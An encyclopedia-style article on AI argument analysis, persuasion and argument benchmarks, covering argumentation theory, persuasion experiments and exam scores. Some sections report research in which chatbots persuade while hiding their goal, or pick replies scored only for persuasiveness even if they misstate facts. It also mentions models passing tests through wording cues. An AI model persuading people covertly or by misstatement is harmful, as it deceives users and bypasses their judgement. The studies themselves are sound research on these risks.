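# Automated argumentation: how AI analyses arguments, builds them and persuades people

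## Arguments, persuasion and how persuasion is measured

Automated argumentation is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to analyse arguments and find their weak points, predict which of them will convince a given audience, and build new ones that persuade. The subject draws on philosophy, computer science and the experimental study of public opinion. Computer scientists began borrowing theories of argument in the 1980s and 1990s for programs that had to reason from conflicting information. Most later projects took on one part of the work, such as picking claims out of a text or scoring the arguments in student essays, but today's chatbots can attempt all of it. The main dispute in the field is over how much of AI's persuasive power in experiments carries over into ordinary life.

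### An argument and its parts

An argument is a claim together with the premises offered as reasons for it. Suppose someone says at a council meeting, "Our city should make buses free, because ridership rose when the next city did so." The claim is that the speaker's city should make buses free, and the only stated premise is that ridership rose when the next city made its buses free.

That premise does not reach the claim by itself. A hidden assumption is an unstated premise that the argument needs if its stated premises are to support its claim, and the bus argument has two obvious ones. Free fares must have caused the rise, rather than, say, a jump in petrol prices that year. And the two cities must be alike in the ways that matter for bus travel. If the next city is compact and full of students while ours sprawls and runs one bus an hour, the same policy might fill very few seats. (A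 stickler would add that the extra riders must be worth the lost fares, since no fact about ridership settles what a city *should* do.)

The comparison between cities makes this an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) gives the general pattern: one thing resembles another in certain known respects, the first has some further feature, so the second has it too. Disputes about analogies usually concern the resemblance, so a critic of free buses would probably start by questioning how similar the cities are.

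People call arguments "good" for several different reasons, which the bus example helps to distinguish. Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true. The bus argument is not valid as it stands, because free buses could be a bad idea here even if ridership rose next door. Anyone can make it valid by adding the premise that a city should always copy a policy that raised ridership next door, but the new premise is then open to doubt. Whether the premises are true is a separate question from whether they support the conclusion. The ridership figures may be correct and still tell us little about our own city. An argument is sound when it is valid and its premises are true.

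Most everyday arguments are not valid and are not meant to be, so a more useful measure is argument strength, which is how well the premises support the claim, regardless of the audience. Strength comes in degrees. We can picture it as the proportion of situations satisfying the premises in which the conclusion also holds. New information can weaken an argument without refuting any premise. Suppose we learn that the next city doubled its number of buses in the month it dropped fares. Ridership still rose there, but the rise now gives much less support to free fares. A valid argument, by contrast, stays valid whatever premises are added. Computer scientists built formal models of attack and defence partly to handle arguments that new information can defeat.

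Persuasiveness is how far an argument moves the beliefs or actions of a given audience. The same sentence about buses might persuade students who ride every day but not drivers. Whether good arguments persuade people is "to a large extent an empirical question", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the evidence it reviews is mixed. Some experiments find that good arguments often sway people. Other research finds that political, religious and moral convictions resist argument when people's sense of identity depends on them. Much seems to depend on the topic, how entrenched the belief is and whether the two sides trust each other. An argument's success with an audience is therefore not a reliable measure of its strength, and an AI system that has learned to persuade has not necessarily learned to argue well.

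### One system for all three jobs

A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is an AI system that is trained on a very large body of text and produces text. A prompt is the text someone gives a model to tell it what to do. Post-training is further training that shapes how a trained model behaves, for example to make it more persuasive.

Because the input and output are both text, a user can switch between the three jobs with little more than a new prompt. For example, they can ask a model what the bus argument assumes, then how a retired driver would probably react to it, and then ask for a reply to a resident who thinks free buses waste money. This ease of switching doesn't show how well models do each job.

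The three jobs also work together inside a single system. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 adults in the UK that used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o for all three. GPT-4o was one of the models that argued with participants. Another version, which the researchers trained further on 56,283 earlier conversations, served as a reward model, scoring each reply by how far it was predicted to shift the participant's belief. In the conversations that used this method, the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest score. Afterwards, GPT-4o identified 466,769 claims in the transcripts that a fact-checker could test. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers, where 1 would be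 a perfect correlation. Researchers use the number of such claims in a conversation, called its claim density, to study why AI persuades.

Picking out factual claims is one of the easier parts of analysis, much easier than noticing that two cities differ in a way that matters. But drafting, scoring and choosing replies is already a complete procedure for producing persuasive text, and the score measures only persuasiveness. If a reply that misstated the ridership figures had the highest predicted effect on a doubtful resident, the system would send it.

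### Persuasion and manipulation

Misstated figures raise the question of when persuasion becomes manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as skipping that process by deceiving them. Many philosophers would define manipulation more broadly, as influence that works by deceiving people or by bypassing their judgement.

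In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, written mostly at Google DeepMind, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use the distinction to define two kinds of AI output. Output is rationally persuasive when it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative when it does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" for both, which matters when comparing papers. They concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", giving the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body.

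Philosophers also disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews the main proposals and finds counterexamples to each. If manipulation is influence that the target doesn't notice, nagging and guilt trips do not count, although they are obvious to the target and most people would call them manipulative. If it is any influence other than a rational one, the definition is too broad, because it includes dressing up for a job interview. Some philosophers define manipulation as tricking someone into adopting a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or a bad reason. That fits Iago's treatment of Othello but again leaves out nagging and peer pressure. Others define it as pressure short of coercion, which covers those two, but most of them accept that this describes only some manipulation. A few philosophers conclude that manipulation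 has no definition and that there are only clearer and less clear cases of it.

This dispute matters for AI because it affects how to classify a common set-up in persuasion research. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot prompted to persuade them with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. If the facts are true and relevant, this seems to fit El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of rational persuasion. But if a hidden purpose is enough to make influence manipulative, as some philosophers hold, the whole conversation was manipulation, however good the facts were.

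Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions beforehand changed their views about half as much as those who saw no notice (6.3 points against 12.6 on a 100-point scale) and rated the conversation as more manipulative. A label saying only that the content was AI-generated made no meaningful difference. These results suggest that the chatbot persuaded people partly because its purpose was concealed, though they don't settle the philosophical question.

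Selective use of facts is even harder to classify. A chatbot could argue for free buses using only true statements and never mention that the next city doubled its fleet. The resident could inspect every reason it gave and would still be misled.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers agree more on how to measure persuasion than on how to define manipulation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical design to compare AI with human persuaders. Each persuadee (the person whose mind the persuader is trying to change) first rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation on an unrelated topic. After two to ten exchanges, the persuadee rated the statement again.

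Random assignment ensures that the groups differ only by chance before the conversation, so a clear gap between them afterwards must come from what happened in it. The control conversation accounts for changes that would have occurred anyway, because people often answer slightly differently the second time, and a few minutes of pleasant conversation may make anyone more agreeable. The first rating lets researchers adjust for where each person started, which makes the estimate more precise. Most of these studies are also preregistered, which means the researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data, so that readers can tell if they later tried many analyses and reported only the one with the most favourable result.

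An invented example shows the arithmetic. A thousand residents rate the statement "our city should make buses free". Half then talk to a chatbot that argues for free buses, and half to a chatbot about gardening. Average support in the first group rises from 40 to 52. In the gardening group it rises from 40 to 43. The first group moved 12 points, but 3 of those would probably have appeared without any persuasion, so the effect is

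(52 − 40) − (43 − 40) = 9 percentage points (pp).

To compare this effect with one measured on another scale, researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers are spread. If the residents' ratings have an SD of 30 points, the effect is 9 ÷ 30 = 0.3 SD. If the residents had started out closer together, with an SD of 15, the same nine points would be 0.6 SD. An effect in SDs therefore depends on both how far the audience moved and how divided it was. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report one result as both 6.77 points and 0.25 SD, which implies an SD of about 27 points.

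An average shift of nine points could mean that everyone moved nine points, or that 18% of people moved fifty and the rest didn't move, so it doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides. When the outcome is an action, however, the effect in percentage points is the difference in the share of people who act. If 30% of the persuaded group sign a petition and 22% of the control group do, the effect is 8 pp.

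Relative figures can make a difference sound larger than it is. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a prompt that asked for facts and evidence made models 27% more persuasive than a bare instruction to persuade, a difference of 2.26 points (10.60 against 8.34). The term "control group" also varies in meaning. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the control group also talked to the persuasive chatbot but received no notice about it. Their 12.6 points is therefore a before-and-after change, comparable to the 12 in the bus example and not to the 9.

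In this design, persuadees may guess what the researchers hope to see and answer accordingly, and no calculation can correct for that. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), which used chatbots to reduce hostility between political camps, says it cannot rule this out and treats effects measured straight after the chat as upper bounds on lasting change. Follow-up surveys help somewhat. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their persuadees five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp. Politeness towards researchers is unlikely to explain a shift that lasts that long, so some of the change was probably real. It is harder to say how much of the original 12.9 pp was real, because the effect would shrink whether people's beliefs had faded or they had stopped being polite.

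Researchers in these studies also pay people to have a conversation they might never have started. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a shift of 0.36 SD after one conversation openly aimed at changing a view, and 0.034 SD after eight weeks of covert persuasion during people's ordinary use of a chatbot.

### What each kind of evidence can tell us

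Controlled experiments establish cause and effect, but only for the people who took part and the conversations they had. Field experiments also assign people at random but let them use a chatbot as they normally would, so the results are closer to real life, although the effects are usually smaller and harder to detect. Theory can work out what would defeat the bus argument, but it cannot predict how the residents will respond to it. To study responses, researchers can use records of past debates in which people changed their minds about things they cared about. Those people also chose what to read and whom to answer, so the message just before a change of mind may not have caused it. Benchmark tests, fixed sets of questions with agreed answers, measure how often a model finds a missing assumption, though usually in arguments much tidier than the ones people make at council meetings. A system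 demonstration proves that a machine did something once, for one audience. Case reports from campaigns and influence operations are good evidence that somebody tried to persuade the public with AI, but they rarely show whether it worked, because they have no control group.

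## Theories of what makes an argument acceptable or convincing

Philosophers and computer scientists have mostly studied when it is reasonable to accept an argument, while psychologists study when people actually accept one. Most of the main theories of both kinds are decades older than LLMs, but they still supply much of the vocabulary for describing what is wrong with an argument. Some are simple enough to work through by hand.

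### Toulmin's layout

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), used the law court as his model for argument. Since Aristotle, logicians had usually set arguments out as two premises and a conclusion. Toulmin thought this hid distinctions that lawyers rely on, such as the difference between testimony about what happened and an interpretation of the statute.

Toulmin begins with a claim that somebody challenges. The challenger may ask "What have you got to go on?", and the facts offered in reply are the data. The challenger may also ask "How do you get there?", which more facts can't answer because the same question applies to them. The answer has to be a warrant, a general rule that permits the step from data of this kind to claims of this kind.

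*The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) lists three further parts. A qualifier shows how firmly the data support the claim, backing explains why the warrant holds, and a rebuttal names circumstances in which the warrant doesn't apply. The table shows Toulmin's example, about a man called Harry, beside one way of filling in the bus argument.

| Part | Harry | Free buses |
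|---|---|---|
| Claim | Harry is a British subject | Our city should make buses free |
| Data | Harry was born in Bermuda | Ridership rose when the next city made its buses free |
| Warrant | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject | A policy that raised ridership in one city is generally worth adopting in a similar one |
| Qualifier | Presumably | Probably |
| Backing | The nationality laws | The record of cities that copied a neighbour's bus policy |
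| Rebuttal | Unless his parents were aliens, or he has become an American | Unless the next city added buses at the same time |

The speaker at the council meeting stated only the claim and the data. The warrant works much like a hidden assumption, except that Toulmin treats it as a rule of inference rather than another premise. This distinction affects what kind of answer an objection needs. Better figures can answer a resident who doubts the ridership data, but a resident who doubts that one city's success tells us anything about another needs backing for the warrant, which more passenger counts from the neighbouring city can't provide.

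What counts as backing also varies by field. Verheij repeats Toulmin's examples, in which a system of classification backs the inference that a whale is a mammal, the law backs the inference that a Bermudan is British, and statistics back the inference that a Saudi Arabian is a Muslim. Toulmin concluded that there is no universal standard for assessing arguments.

The layout is harder to apply to real texts than it looks in the table. Toulmin conceded that the same sentence can report a fact in one situation and authorise an inference in another. *Toulmin's Problematic Notion of Warrant* goes further, arguing that it is a mistake to look for a statement in a text that expresses the warrant, or to apply the distinction between data, warrant and backing to texts at all. If that is right, a program that is meant to label the warrant in each paragraph of a speech will often have no warrant to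 label. Somebody has to work out what the warrant would be, which is harder than labelling.

### Argument schemes and their critical questions

The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued common types of everyday argument and the ways each type goes wrong. *Argumentation Schemes* (Macagno, Walton and Reed, 2017) describes these types, called schemes, as stereotypical patterns of inference, such as argument from expert opinion, from cause to effect and from analogy. Walton, Reed and Macagno published a list of more than sixty schemes in 2008. Most schemes support their conclusions only provisionally, so each comes with critical questions about its possible weak points, which a critic can use to look for objections.

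Walton (2012), in *Story Similarity in Arguments from Analogy*, puts the pattern of analogy into letters: proposition A is true in case C1, so it is also true in C2, a similar case. There are three critical questions:

1. Do C1 and C2 differ in ways that undermine the similarity?
2. Is A really the right conclusion about C1?
3. Is there another case, C3, that also resembles C1 but calls for a different conclusion?

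In the bus argument, C1 is the next city, C2 is ours, and A is the proposition that free buses are good policy. One answer to the question about differences is that the next city has compact streets and many students, while ours is sprawling and has hourly buses. Some differences, such as the color of the buses, don't weaken the analogy.

The question about C1 is whether free buses were a good idea even in the neighbouring city. The riders may have come because the city doubled its fleet, or the lost fares may have cost more than the extra journeys were worth. For the question about a third case, a critic would look for a city that was just as compact and full of students but gained hardly any riders when it dropped its fares.

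Asking whether A is true in C1 also shows that the speaker has made two arguments. In the first, which is causal, the speaker infers from the rise in ridership that free fares succeeded next door. In the second, which is an analogy, the speaker infers from that success that free fares would succeed in our city. Macagno and colleagues recommend using a separate scheme for each step of a complex argument, so the causal step has its own critical questions.

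The remaining problem is what makes two cases similar. Walton doubts that a general impression of likeness is enough. He suggests comparing the stories behind the cases and treating them as similar if both fit the same abstract sequence of events. Here the sequence might be that fares fall, people who used to drive try the bus, and enough of them keep using it. If our buses come once an hour, drivers who try one probably won't keep using it, so our case wouldn't fit the sequence.

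Schemes suggest useful critical questions, but they don't specify how much an answer weakens the argument. There may also be too many schemes. Macagno and colleagues note that researchers in argument mining, the automatic extraction of arguments from text, have found the list too long to use conveniently, and that students often confuse one scheme with another. An LLM can at least be given the whole list, and researchers are now testing whether models can write good critical questions themselves.

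### Dung's argumentation frameworks

Critical questions lead to objections, which can be answered in turn. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) gives a method for working out which arguments are still acceptable after all the objections and replies have been made. An old saying, that whoever has the last word laughs best, inspired the method.

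Dung ignores what the arguments say. An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), in which AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a relation recording which argument attacks which. It is easiest to picture as dots joined by arrows. Three definitions do most of the work:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks any argument in it.
- A set defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. (Dung says that the argument is "acceptable with respect to" the set.)
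- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

Suppose the council hears three arguments about the next city:

- **R** (ridership): our city should make buses free, because ridership rose when the next city did so.
- **D** (doubling): the next city doubled its number of buses that month, so the rise doesn't show that free fares work.
- **L** (lines): the new buses all went to a new airport line, and ridership rose just as much on the old lines.

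D attacks R, and L attacks D. The set {R} is conflict-free but not admissible, because R does not attack D. The set {R, L} is admissible, because L defends R against D. The set {L} is also admissible because nothing attacks L, and the empty set is admissible because it has no members to defend.

To choose among the admissible sets, Dung defines a function F. For any set S, F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged, and it contains what a cautious reasoner should accept. For a finite graph, we can find it by starting with the empty set and applying F until nothing new appears:

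F(∅) = {L}

F({L}) = {L, R}

F({L, R}) = {L, R}

The empty set attacks nothing, so it defends only L, the only argument with no attackers. The second step adds R, because L attacks D, which is R's only attacker. D is never added, because nothing attacks L. The third step adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {L, R} and the case for free buses is accepted.

Suppose someone now points out that the passenger counters on the old lines were faulty. This argument, M (for miscount), attacks L, so the calculation becomes F(∅) = {M}, F({M}) = {M, D} and F({M, D}) = {M, D}. The case for free buses is now rejected, although nobody has disputed that ridership rose next door. Dung showed that most of the major formal systems for reasoning with incomplete information were special cases of the framework.

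When two arguments attack each other and no other argument affects them, the method accepts neither. Dung uses the standard example of Richard Nixon. As a Republican, he was presumably not a pacifist, but as a Quaker, he presumably was. Each argument has an attacker, so the first step accepts nothing and the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defines preferred extensions, which are admissible sets that cannot be made larger. The Nixon example has two, one for each conclusion, so both positions are defensible, but there is no reason to choose one over the other.

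The basic framework also treats every attack the same and doesn't represent degrees of argument strength. If M were only a rumour and nobody replied to it, it would still make the case for free buses unacceptable. Dung acknowledged that some attacks may be more "deadly" than others but left most of that problem to later work.

### Audiences that rank values differently

Many disputes persist even when both sides know the same facts and accept that the other side has a point. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), gives the example of taxes. Some people want to raise them to promote equality, and others want to lower them to promote enterprise. Both groups may agree about the effects of each policy and think equality and enterprise are both good, but they disagree about which matters more.

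Bench-Capon adds to Dung's framework a set of values, a label showing which value each argument promotes, and a set of audiences, each defined by how it ranks the values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Otherwise it succeeds, even when both arguments promote the same value. All audiences start with the same attacks, but each discards those that fail under its own ranking.

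Suppose three people speak at the council meeting. The first wants free fares so that residents without cars can afford to travel. This argument promotes the value of access. The second wants to spend the money on extra buses instead, because a free bus once an hour is of little use to those residents. This argument also promotes access, and it attacks the first argument. The third objects that extra buses would raise taxes. This argument promotes low taxes, and it attacks the second.

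An audience that ranks low taxes above access ends up in favour of free fares, because the tax objection defeats the argument for extra buses and nothing else attacks free fares. For an audience that ranks access above low taxes, the tax objection fails. The argument for extra buses then defeats the one for free fares, since both promote access, and this audience ends up in favour of extra buses. It still accepts the tax objection as a fair point, but doesn't think it outweighs the benefit.

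The people who care most about taxes support free fares, but this graph contains no argument that free fares cost money too. They might well change their minds if somebody made that argument.

Some arguments survive under every ranking. Bench-Capon calls them objectively acceptable and illustrates them with a case from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own and takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out. The first argument is that Hal may take it to save his life. The objection is that this infringes Carla's property rights, and the reply is that it doesn't if Hal compensates her. A further argument, again based on the value of life, is that Hal need not pay if he can't afford to, since nobody should die because they are poor.

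An audience that puts property first concludes that Hal owes compensation, and one that puts life first concludes that he doesn't. Both, however, conclude that he was justified in taking the insulin, so a speaker could persuade a mixed audience of that without changing anybody's values.

Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank highest, because rejecting a fact for the sake of a value would be wishful thinking. If the council proved that extra buses would not raise taxes, the tax objection would fail for every audience. Checking every possible audience can take a long time, since five values can be ranked in 120 ways, but Bench-Capon expects most disputes to involve only a few values, often two.

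### How people weigh arguments

The graph shows how residents should reason, but they may not reason that way. The best-known psychological theory of how people respond to arguments is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986. "Elaboration" means thinking a message through. People sometimes weigh the arguments carefully (the central route) and sometimes rely on surface cues, such as how expert the speaker seems (the peripheral route). Macmillan's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* explains that the route they take depends on their motivation and ability. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, attitudes formed by careful weighing last longer, resist counter-persuasion better and predict behaviour more reliably.

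The model predicts that the effect of a very long message packed with facts will depend on the reader. Readers who care about buses and have time to think should respond to the quality of the facts, so weak ones will add little and may even weaken the case. Readers who don't much care should take the number of facts as a sign that the case is good. Petty and Cacioppo tested this in 1984 by giving students either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. The number of arguments mattered more to students whom the issue would not affect, while the quality mattered more to those it would.

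A common criticism is that researchers can use the model to explain almost any result afterwards. For example, a long message may persuade readers because its length serves as a cue or because it contains more real reasons, or it may tire them until they stop weighing reasons. To test the model properly, researchers have to measure or control how much people care about the issue before showing them the message, as Petty and Cacioppo did.

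In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly to help people convince others and judge the arguments others offer them. This would explain why people are biased and rather lazy when they make their own case, since it takes less effort to offer a weak reason and wait for an objection than to find a strong one. People would also be more careful with others' arguments, because accepting a bad one can harm them.

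An experiment that Mercier published with Emmanuel Trouche and other colleagues in 2016 fits this account. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave their reasons, then evaluated answers and reasons that supposedly came from someone else, though one set was their own. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier, and they were more likely to reject it when it was wrong.

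On this view, a long message full of facts should persuade people when the facts support the claim, and padding should have little effect. But people can judge whether a fact supports a claim without knowing whether it is true. A resident at the council meeting can see that passenger numbers on the old lines are relevant, but cannot check them there and has to judge whether the figures sound plausible and the speaker seems trustworthy. A fluent persuader with invented figures could therefore mislead even careful reasoners.

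The two theories disagree most clearly about a message with many true but irrelevant facts. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that it will still persuade readers who don't much care about the issue, while Mercier and Sperber's theory gives more reason to expect that those readers will notice the facts are irrelevant. Experiments on claim density help answer this question only if they separate the number of facts from their quality. How long the effect lasts is weaker evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues found in their follow-up that the effect had faded steeply, which is consistent with people having relied on surface cues, but carefully formed opinions can fade too.

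### From a given graph to a real audience

Dung divides an argumentation system into two units. One generates the arguments and the attacks between them, and the other, a logic program of just two clauses, works out which arguments are acceptable. Nearly all the difficulty of dealing with ordinary speech is in generating the arguments and attacks, and Dung assumes these are already given. Bench-Capon likewise assumes that the people in a dispute already agree on which arguments to consider and on the attacks between them.

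At a real council meeting, an analyst has to decide how to record each remark. When a resident says "we only get one bus an hour", the analyst could treat it as an attack on the comparison with the next city, an argument for extra buses, or a complaint with no bearing on fares. Each reading gives a different graph and possibly a different verdict.

The verdict is also all or nothing. The value-based framework can show that an audience that puts low taxes first should accept free fares, given the three arguments it has heard. A real resident with those priorities might increase their support from 40 to 43 on a 100-point scale, or not change it at all, and we couldn't predict which from the graph.

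## Tests of finding flaws, hidden assumptions and relevant evidence

Before applying Dung's method to a council meeting, someone has to find the arguments in what people said and notice what might defeat them. Researchers have split this work into tasks and built benchmarks for each.

| Task | Input | Output | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument mining | A document | Its claims and premises, and the links between them | Match with human labels |
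| Missing premise | A claim and its stated premise | The unstated premise, either chosen or written | Share of correct choices, or similarity to a model answer |
| Naming a fallacy | An argument | The name of a fallacy, or "none" | Match with human labels |
| Critical questions | A speech or post from a debate | Three questions that challenge it | Share of questions that people find useful |
| Strengthening and weakening | A conclusion, its premise and a new fact | "Strengthens" or "weakens" | Share of correct answers |

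The best models now get nearly full marks on exam questions about arguments. They do much worse when the text is messy and they have no list of answers to choose from, although most of the evidence for this comes from models more than a year old.

### Argument mining

A program that mines arguments first picks out the passages that belong to an argument. It then labels each one as a claim or a premise, and works out which premises support or attack which claims. In a transcript of a council meeting, it should skip "thank you, chair", mark "our city should make buses free" as a claim, and link that claim to a premise about ridership in a neighbouring city.

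Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), in *ArgBench*, combined 33 older datasets into 46 tasks, including many of this kind, and tried eleven models on them. Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Suppose a model labels ten sentences as premises, people labelled eight, and six sentences are on both lists. The model's precision is 6/10, its recall is 6/8, and

F1 = 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 ÷ (0.6 + 0.75) = 0.67.

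Ajjour and colleagues calculate this for each label and take the average, so a model can't score well by always choosing the commonest label.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, did best. With four worked examples in the prompt, it averaged 0.60 on argument mining. It scored only 0.21 on one collection of web discussions, where it had to mark exactly where each argumentative passage began and ended. The scoring there is so strict that a whole passage counts as wrong if the model includes the word "because" and the human annotators left it out. The best of the smaller models that Ajjour and colleagues trained on that collection reached only 0.27, so part of the difficulty is probably guessing where the annotators placed the boundaries.

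### Supplying a missing premise

Hidden assumptions are hard to test because many premises could connect the same two statements. One ArgBench task avoids this problem by giving the model a claim and two possible warrants, or connecting premises. The model has to pick the one that fits, so random guessing is right half the time. For the bus argument, the pair might be "people here would ride more if it cost nothing" and "people here care how often buses come, not what they cost".

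A model can also answer such questions correctly for bad reasons. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) cites a well-known case from 2019. BERT, an early language model, had come within three points of untrained people on a test of this kind. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao showed that its whole advantage over guessing came from cues in the wording of the options, such as the word "not". When they rewrote the test so that the cues no longer helped, BERT did no better than guessing.

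More recent work has tried to make models compare the options properly. *Multi-Agent LLM Debate Unveils the Premise Left Unsaid* (2025) reports that two models discussing the candidates chose correctly more often than a single model. The benefit came from revising answers in response to the other model. Accuracy fell when the researchers made each model defend an assigned answer.

The alternative is to have the model write the premise, which is closer to what a critic does but much harder to mark. ArgBench uses software that measures how similar the model's text is to a reference answer. Across the writing tasks, which include this one, all eleven models averaged between 0.79 and 0.87, so the measure barely separates good models from weak ones. It also captures meaning poorly. "Free fares caused the rise" and "free fares did not cause the rise" are nearly the same string of words, while a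 good premise that the reference author never thought of may look quite different from the reference. Ajjour and colleagues acknowledge that the measure's reliability is limited, and for one of the writing tasks they paid people to rate a sample of the output.

### A law-school question about buses

The Law School Admission Test (LSAT) is a multiple-choice exam that American law schools use to select students. About two-thirds of the questions on a recent test were on logical reasoning, and many of those ask about assumptions, flaws and evidence. Here is an invented example of such a question.

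> Last year a neighbouring city made its buses free, and ridership rose. So if our city makes its buses free, more people here will ride them.
>
> Which of the following is an assumption on which the argument depends?
>
> (A) Free fares are the cheapest way to get more people onto buses.
>
> (B) Free fares caused all of the rise in the neighbouring city.
>
> (C) Free fares caused at least part of the rise in the neighbouring city.
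>
> (D) Everyone in our city lives near a bus stop.
>
> (E) Ridership in our city has been falling.

It helps to look for the gap before reading the options. As before, the argument assumes without saying so that free fares caused the rise and that our city is similar enough to the next one.

We can check an option by supposing it is false and seeing whether the argument still holds. It does for A, D and E. If A is false, some other policy would attract riders more cheaply, but free fares could still attract them. If D is false, some people live too far from a stop to benefit, but the others may still ride more. If E is false, ridership here is steady or growing, but it could grow further.

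The answer is C. If C is false, free fares caused none of the rise, and the next city's experience gives us no reason to expect more riders here. B is easy to mistake for the assumption we need, but the argument can hold without it. If B is false, something else caused some of the rise, but free fares may still have caused the rest.

Other questions on the exam ask which new fact would most strengthen or weaken an argument. The bus argument would be stronger if a third city, as spread out as ours, had gained riders when it dropped its fares and changed nothing else. That would make it more likely both that free fares attract riders and that they would do so in a place like ours. The argument would be weaker if petrol prices had jumped in the month when the next city dropped its fares, because that could also explain the rise. The price jump wouldn't show that C is false, since free fares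 may still have brought in some of the new riders.

Computer scientists call an inference defeasible if new information can defeat its conclusion. The standard dataset, which Rachel Rudinger and colleagues published in 2020, pairs a premise with a conclusion that it makes likely but not certain, then adds a new fact. The model has to label the fact as a strengthener or a weakener. Every added fact is one or the other, so the dataset doesn't test whether a model can recognise irrelevant facts, which are common in debates such as council meetings.

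### Exam scores

Two large collections of exam questions have served as benchmarks since 2020. ReClor has 6,138 questions from the LSAT and the GMAT, a business-school admission test, and LogiQA takes its questions from China's civil service exam. Weihao Yu and colleagues, who built ReClor, found that models could answer many of its questions from the answer options alone. On the remaining questions, the models of the time did little better than guess. *DivLogicEval* (2025) adds that a higher score need not mean better logic, because common sense may be enough to answer some items in both collections. In the example above, someone familiar with buses might pick C without following the argument.

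In 2023, GPT-3.5 scored 149 out of 180 on the LSAT, better than about 40% of test takers, and GPT-4 scored 163, better than about 88%. The clearest results for more recent models come from *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026). Ku tested eight reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, on the April 2025 exam. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got all 77 questions right. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 missed one each, and GPT-5's result still counts as a perfect 180. The median score among students admitted to Harvard Law School is 174.

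Leaked questions can't explain these scores, because the training data of all eight models ended before that exam came out. Ku also gave the models 1,037 older questions they could have seen in training. If they had memorised the answers, they should have done noticeably better on these than on the new exam, but none of the six larger models scored more than 2.5 percentage points higher. Ku then shuffled the answer options, which can expose a preference for certain positions, and GPT-5's accuracy on the older questions fell from 98.8% to 98.7%. Shuffling wouldn't reveal a cue in an option's wording, though, because the wording moves with the option.

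Switching off the phase in which the models write out their reasoning steps lowered GPT-5's score on the older logical-reasoning questions from 99.1% to 95.3%, and Claude Opus 4's from 97.9% to 94.0%. The quality of the steps matters too. One question about early paper currency depends on the assumption that certain playing cards were made of paper. DeepSeek-R1 found this assumption, but a much smaller model trained to imitate its reasoning wrote in the same style and chose an irrelevant option about when playing cards reached Massachusetts. The two small models in the study got fewer than two-thirds of the questions right.

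Step-by-step reasoning doesn't always help. When Ajjour and colleagues told GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, to think step by step, its average score on tasks involving fallacies, warrants and similar concepts fell from 0.56 to 0.47. For other models, they traced many such errors to emotional language in the arguments and to answers that ignored the instructions. LSAT passages are calm and carefully edited, so the exam hardly tests whether emotional language causes errors.

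Ku groups strengthen and weaken questions with the rest of logical reasoning, so they have no separate score. But GPT-5 missed only about six of the 633 older logical-reasoning questions, so it is unlikely to be seriously weak at a type of question that appears on every test. *Thomson* (2026), which tests models on 1,000 ReClor questions, describes the best models as still struggling with them. That description is hard to reconcile with Ku's results, since many ReClor questions come from the LSAT, and it is probably out of date.

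### Naming fallacies

A fallacy is a common type of bad argument that is easily mistaken for a good one. A program that detects fallacies has to decide whether an argument commits one and, if so, which. Singh and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks test only whether a program can tell which fallacy an argument commits.

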